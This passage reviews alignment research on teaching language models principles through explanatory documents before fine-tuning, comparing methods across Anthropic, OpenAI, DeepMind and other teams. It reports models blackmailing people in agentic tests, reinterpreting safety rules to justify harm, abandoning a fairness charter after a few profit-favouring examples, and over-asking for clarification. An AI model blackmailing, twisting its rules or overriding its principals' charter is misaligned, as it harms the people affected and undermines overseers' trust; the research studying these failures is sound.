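Results outside the original test are more informative because a model can learn to recognise one kind of dilemma. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic also trained on the dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude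 Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a mixture of the two reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the mixture contained no examples of the blackmail scenario. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

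### Explaining the rules before fine-tuning

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested documents of this kind in a setting where the examples can't determine what the model should learn, as with the reward model for which the longer answer was always the more accurate one. Their training conversations express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, which could come from valuing affordable things or from valuing American things.

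Before this fine-tuning, one model was trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for America. Both were then fine-tuned on identical conversations. The first model tended to prefer cheaper items when asked about art, transport or fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The stated reason influenced what the models learned from the same examples. Lampinen and colleagues had found the same effect in agents that learned to choose objects by colour, shape or texture.

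The team then applied the method to agentic misalignment, using documents that explained, for instance, how fear of being replaced can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations.

| Model | No extra training | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column shows results from the imitation stage of deliberative alignment without its reinforcement learning, so it probably understates how well that method works. Models trained on 41 million tokens of documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of misbehaviour. For Qwen3-32B, this advantage disappeared at the largest amounts of data when the conversations included reasoning, because both methods reduced misbehaviour to nearly zero. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*,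 one of the researchers explained that these tests started from finished chat models, whereas midtraining normally comes before any chat training.

To test whether explanations matter, Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a specification with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but the reasons worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with more rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because the longer list of rules controls for length and detail, this comparison is better evidence for the value of reasons than anything in *Teaching Claude Why*.

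Both Anthropic studies compare text with demonstrations, and neither trains a model on preference labels for the same situations. The 28-fold and 60-fold reductions are in machine-written examples, so they don't measure how many human labels the text could replace. Anthropic also designed the methods, trained the models and wrote much of the testing material in *Teaching Claude Why*.

### Tests by other teams

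Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models. They noted that documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, with no help from the cheese. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the trait, the effect that matters is what the documents and examples achieve together beyond their separate effects:

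$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{examples}}-T_{\text{documents}}+T_{\text{neither}}.$$

Of the 12 such effects (two traits in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama, which Li and colleagues had used, showed the effect for America but not for affordability. The results on agentic misalignment held up much better. In the team's own training runs on Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment rate was 6% with documents and 44% without.

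Baines and colleagues also invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk can follow a charter that shares work out fairly or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer. In cases where the two policies gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

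The other 8,028 examples fit both policies equally well, so every example that could distinguish between them favoured profit. This makes the result less strange, despite the small percentage. Text can determine what a model learns when the examples are ambiguous, but here a few consistent examples outweighed an enormous amount of text. In the Qwen2.5-32B replication, misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the conversations were given responses that violated the specification. It was 65% without the documents, so the text still offered some protection.

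In conversation, the charter models described and endorsed the charter about as often whether or not they were trained on the 164 examples. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, had found that models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. Their models all had similar fine-tuning, so the documents were the main difference between them. A model's knowledge of its principles may predict its behaviour only if later training has not taught it to act otherwise.

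Two other developers have had mixed results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about fictional AIs that behave well, including their reasons for rejecting the alternative. Another copy was trained on text about AIs that behave badly. After both were trained to solve mathematical and coding problems, they scored about the same on most realistic tests. The documents described invented scenarios rather than explaining a specification for the model itself, so the result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's.

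Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports an informal attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. After weeks of failures, training on conversations that showed the desired traits improved behaviour on all four safety tests, and training on documents about the traits helped on most of them. Early versions could list the traits without acting on them. The team once tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and it began asking even about "What is 1+1?". Every example had involved an unclear request, so the model learned to ask whether or not the request was clear. The team suspects that documents work better if they explain when a trait should give way to something else, but didn't test this separately.

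The same team also made preference pairs by generating one response with a trait from its list in the prompt and one without it, so the labels came from the written traits rather than from people. Training on these pairs sometimes worked slightly better than imitating the good responses alone.

### Whether the labels are only hidden

One objection is that these methods still depend on human labels. A model can apply "be harmless" to a new case only if it already knows what people count as harm, and it may know that from earlier training on human judgements. The model that wrote the critiques and revisions in *Constitutional AI* had trained on human choices about helpfulness. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote and rewrote the advice examples, had similar training on a larger scale. On this view, the principle is a short instruction to use what the model already learned from human labels.

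The objection is partly right, but narrower than it may seem. In the main version of *Constitutional AI*, the model that compared responses was pre-trained but had no preference training. It had learned about harm from ordinary human writing, which contains many judgements that nobody collected as labels. Bai and colleagues expected that helpfulness could also be taught without human labels, but left this to future work.

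An invented rulebook is a cleaner test because no earlier labels could have covered it. The charter in the trading experiment had seven clauses that could decide a case, and in one version fine-tuning demonstrated only five of them. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 53% of the time when trained on the documents and 19% when not. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed it 37% and 26% of the time. The documents therefore taught the models something that earlier labels had not. But even the larger model broke the rules nearly half the time on these clauses, and the gains shrank when the team replaced worked examples of the clauses in the documents with general descriptions. The charter's tie-breaking rules are also fairly arbitrary, so understanding its purpose would not help a model work them out.

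Defenders of the approach can also accept the objection and reply that developers pay for the earlier labels once and reuse them. Suppose the 135,296 helpfulness choices behind *Constitutional AI* supported ten further behaviours, each specified by principles. Even if all those labels were attributed to the ten behaviours, each would account for only about 13,500, and an eleventh would need no new ones. Bai and colleagues developed the method partly to avoid collecting new labels whenever the objective changed. Their old harmlessness labels, for example, rewarded evasive answers. Editing a sentence is enough to correct a principle, but to correct those labels they would have had to pay people to judge the responses again.

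Reusing earlier judgements also spreads any mistakes in them, and it works only where they still apply. Kutasov and colleagues tried filtering their dilemma examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for ordinary training. This worked even worse than the filter that left misbehaviour at 15%, and the team thinks the reward model poorly captured how an agent should behave in such situations. Most of Anthropic's alignment training at the time had consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools, and the labels from those conversations didn't cover the new kind of work.
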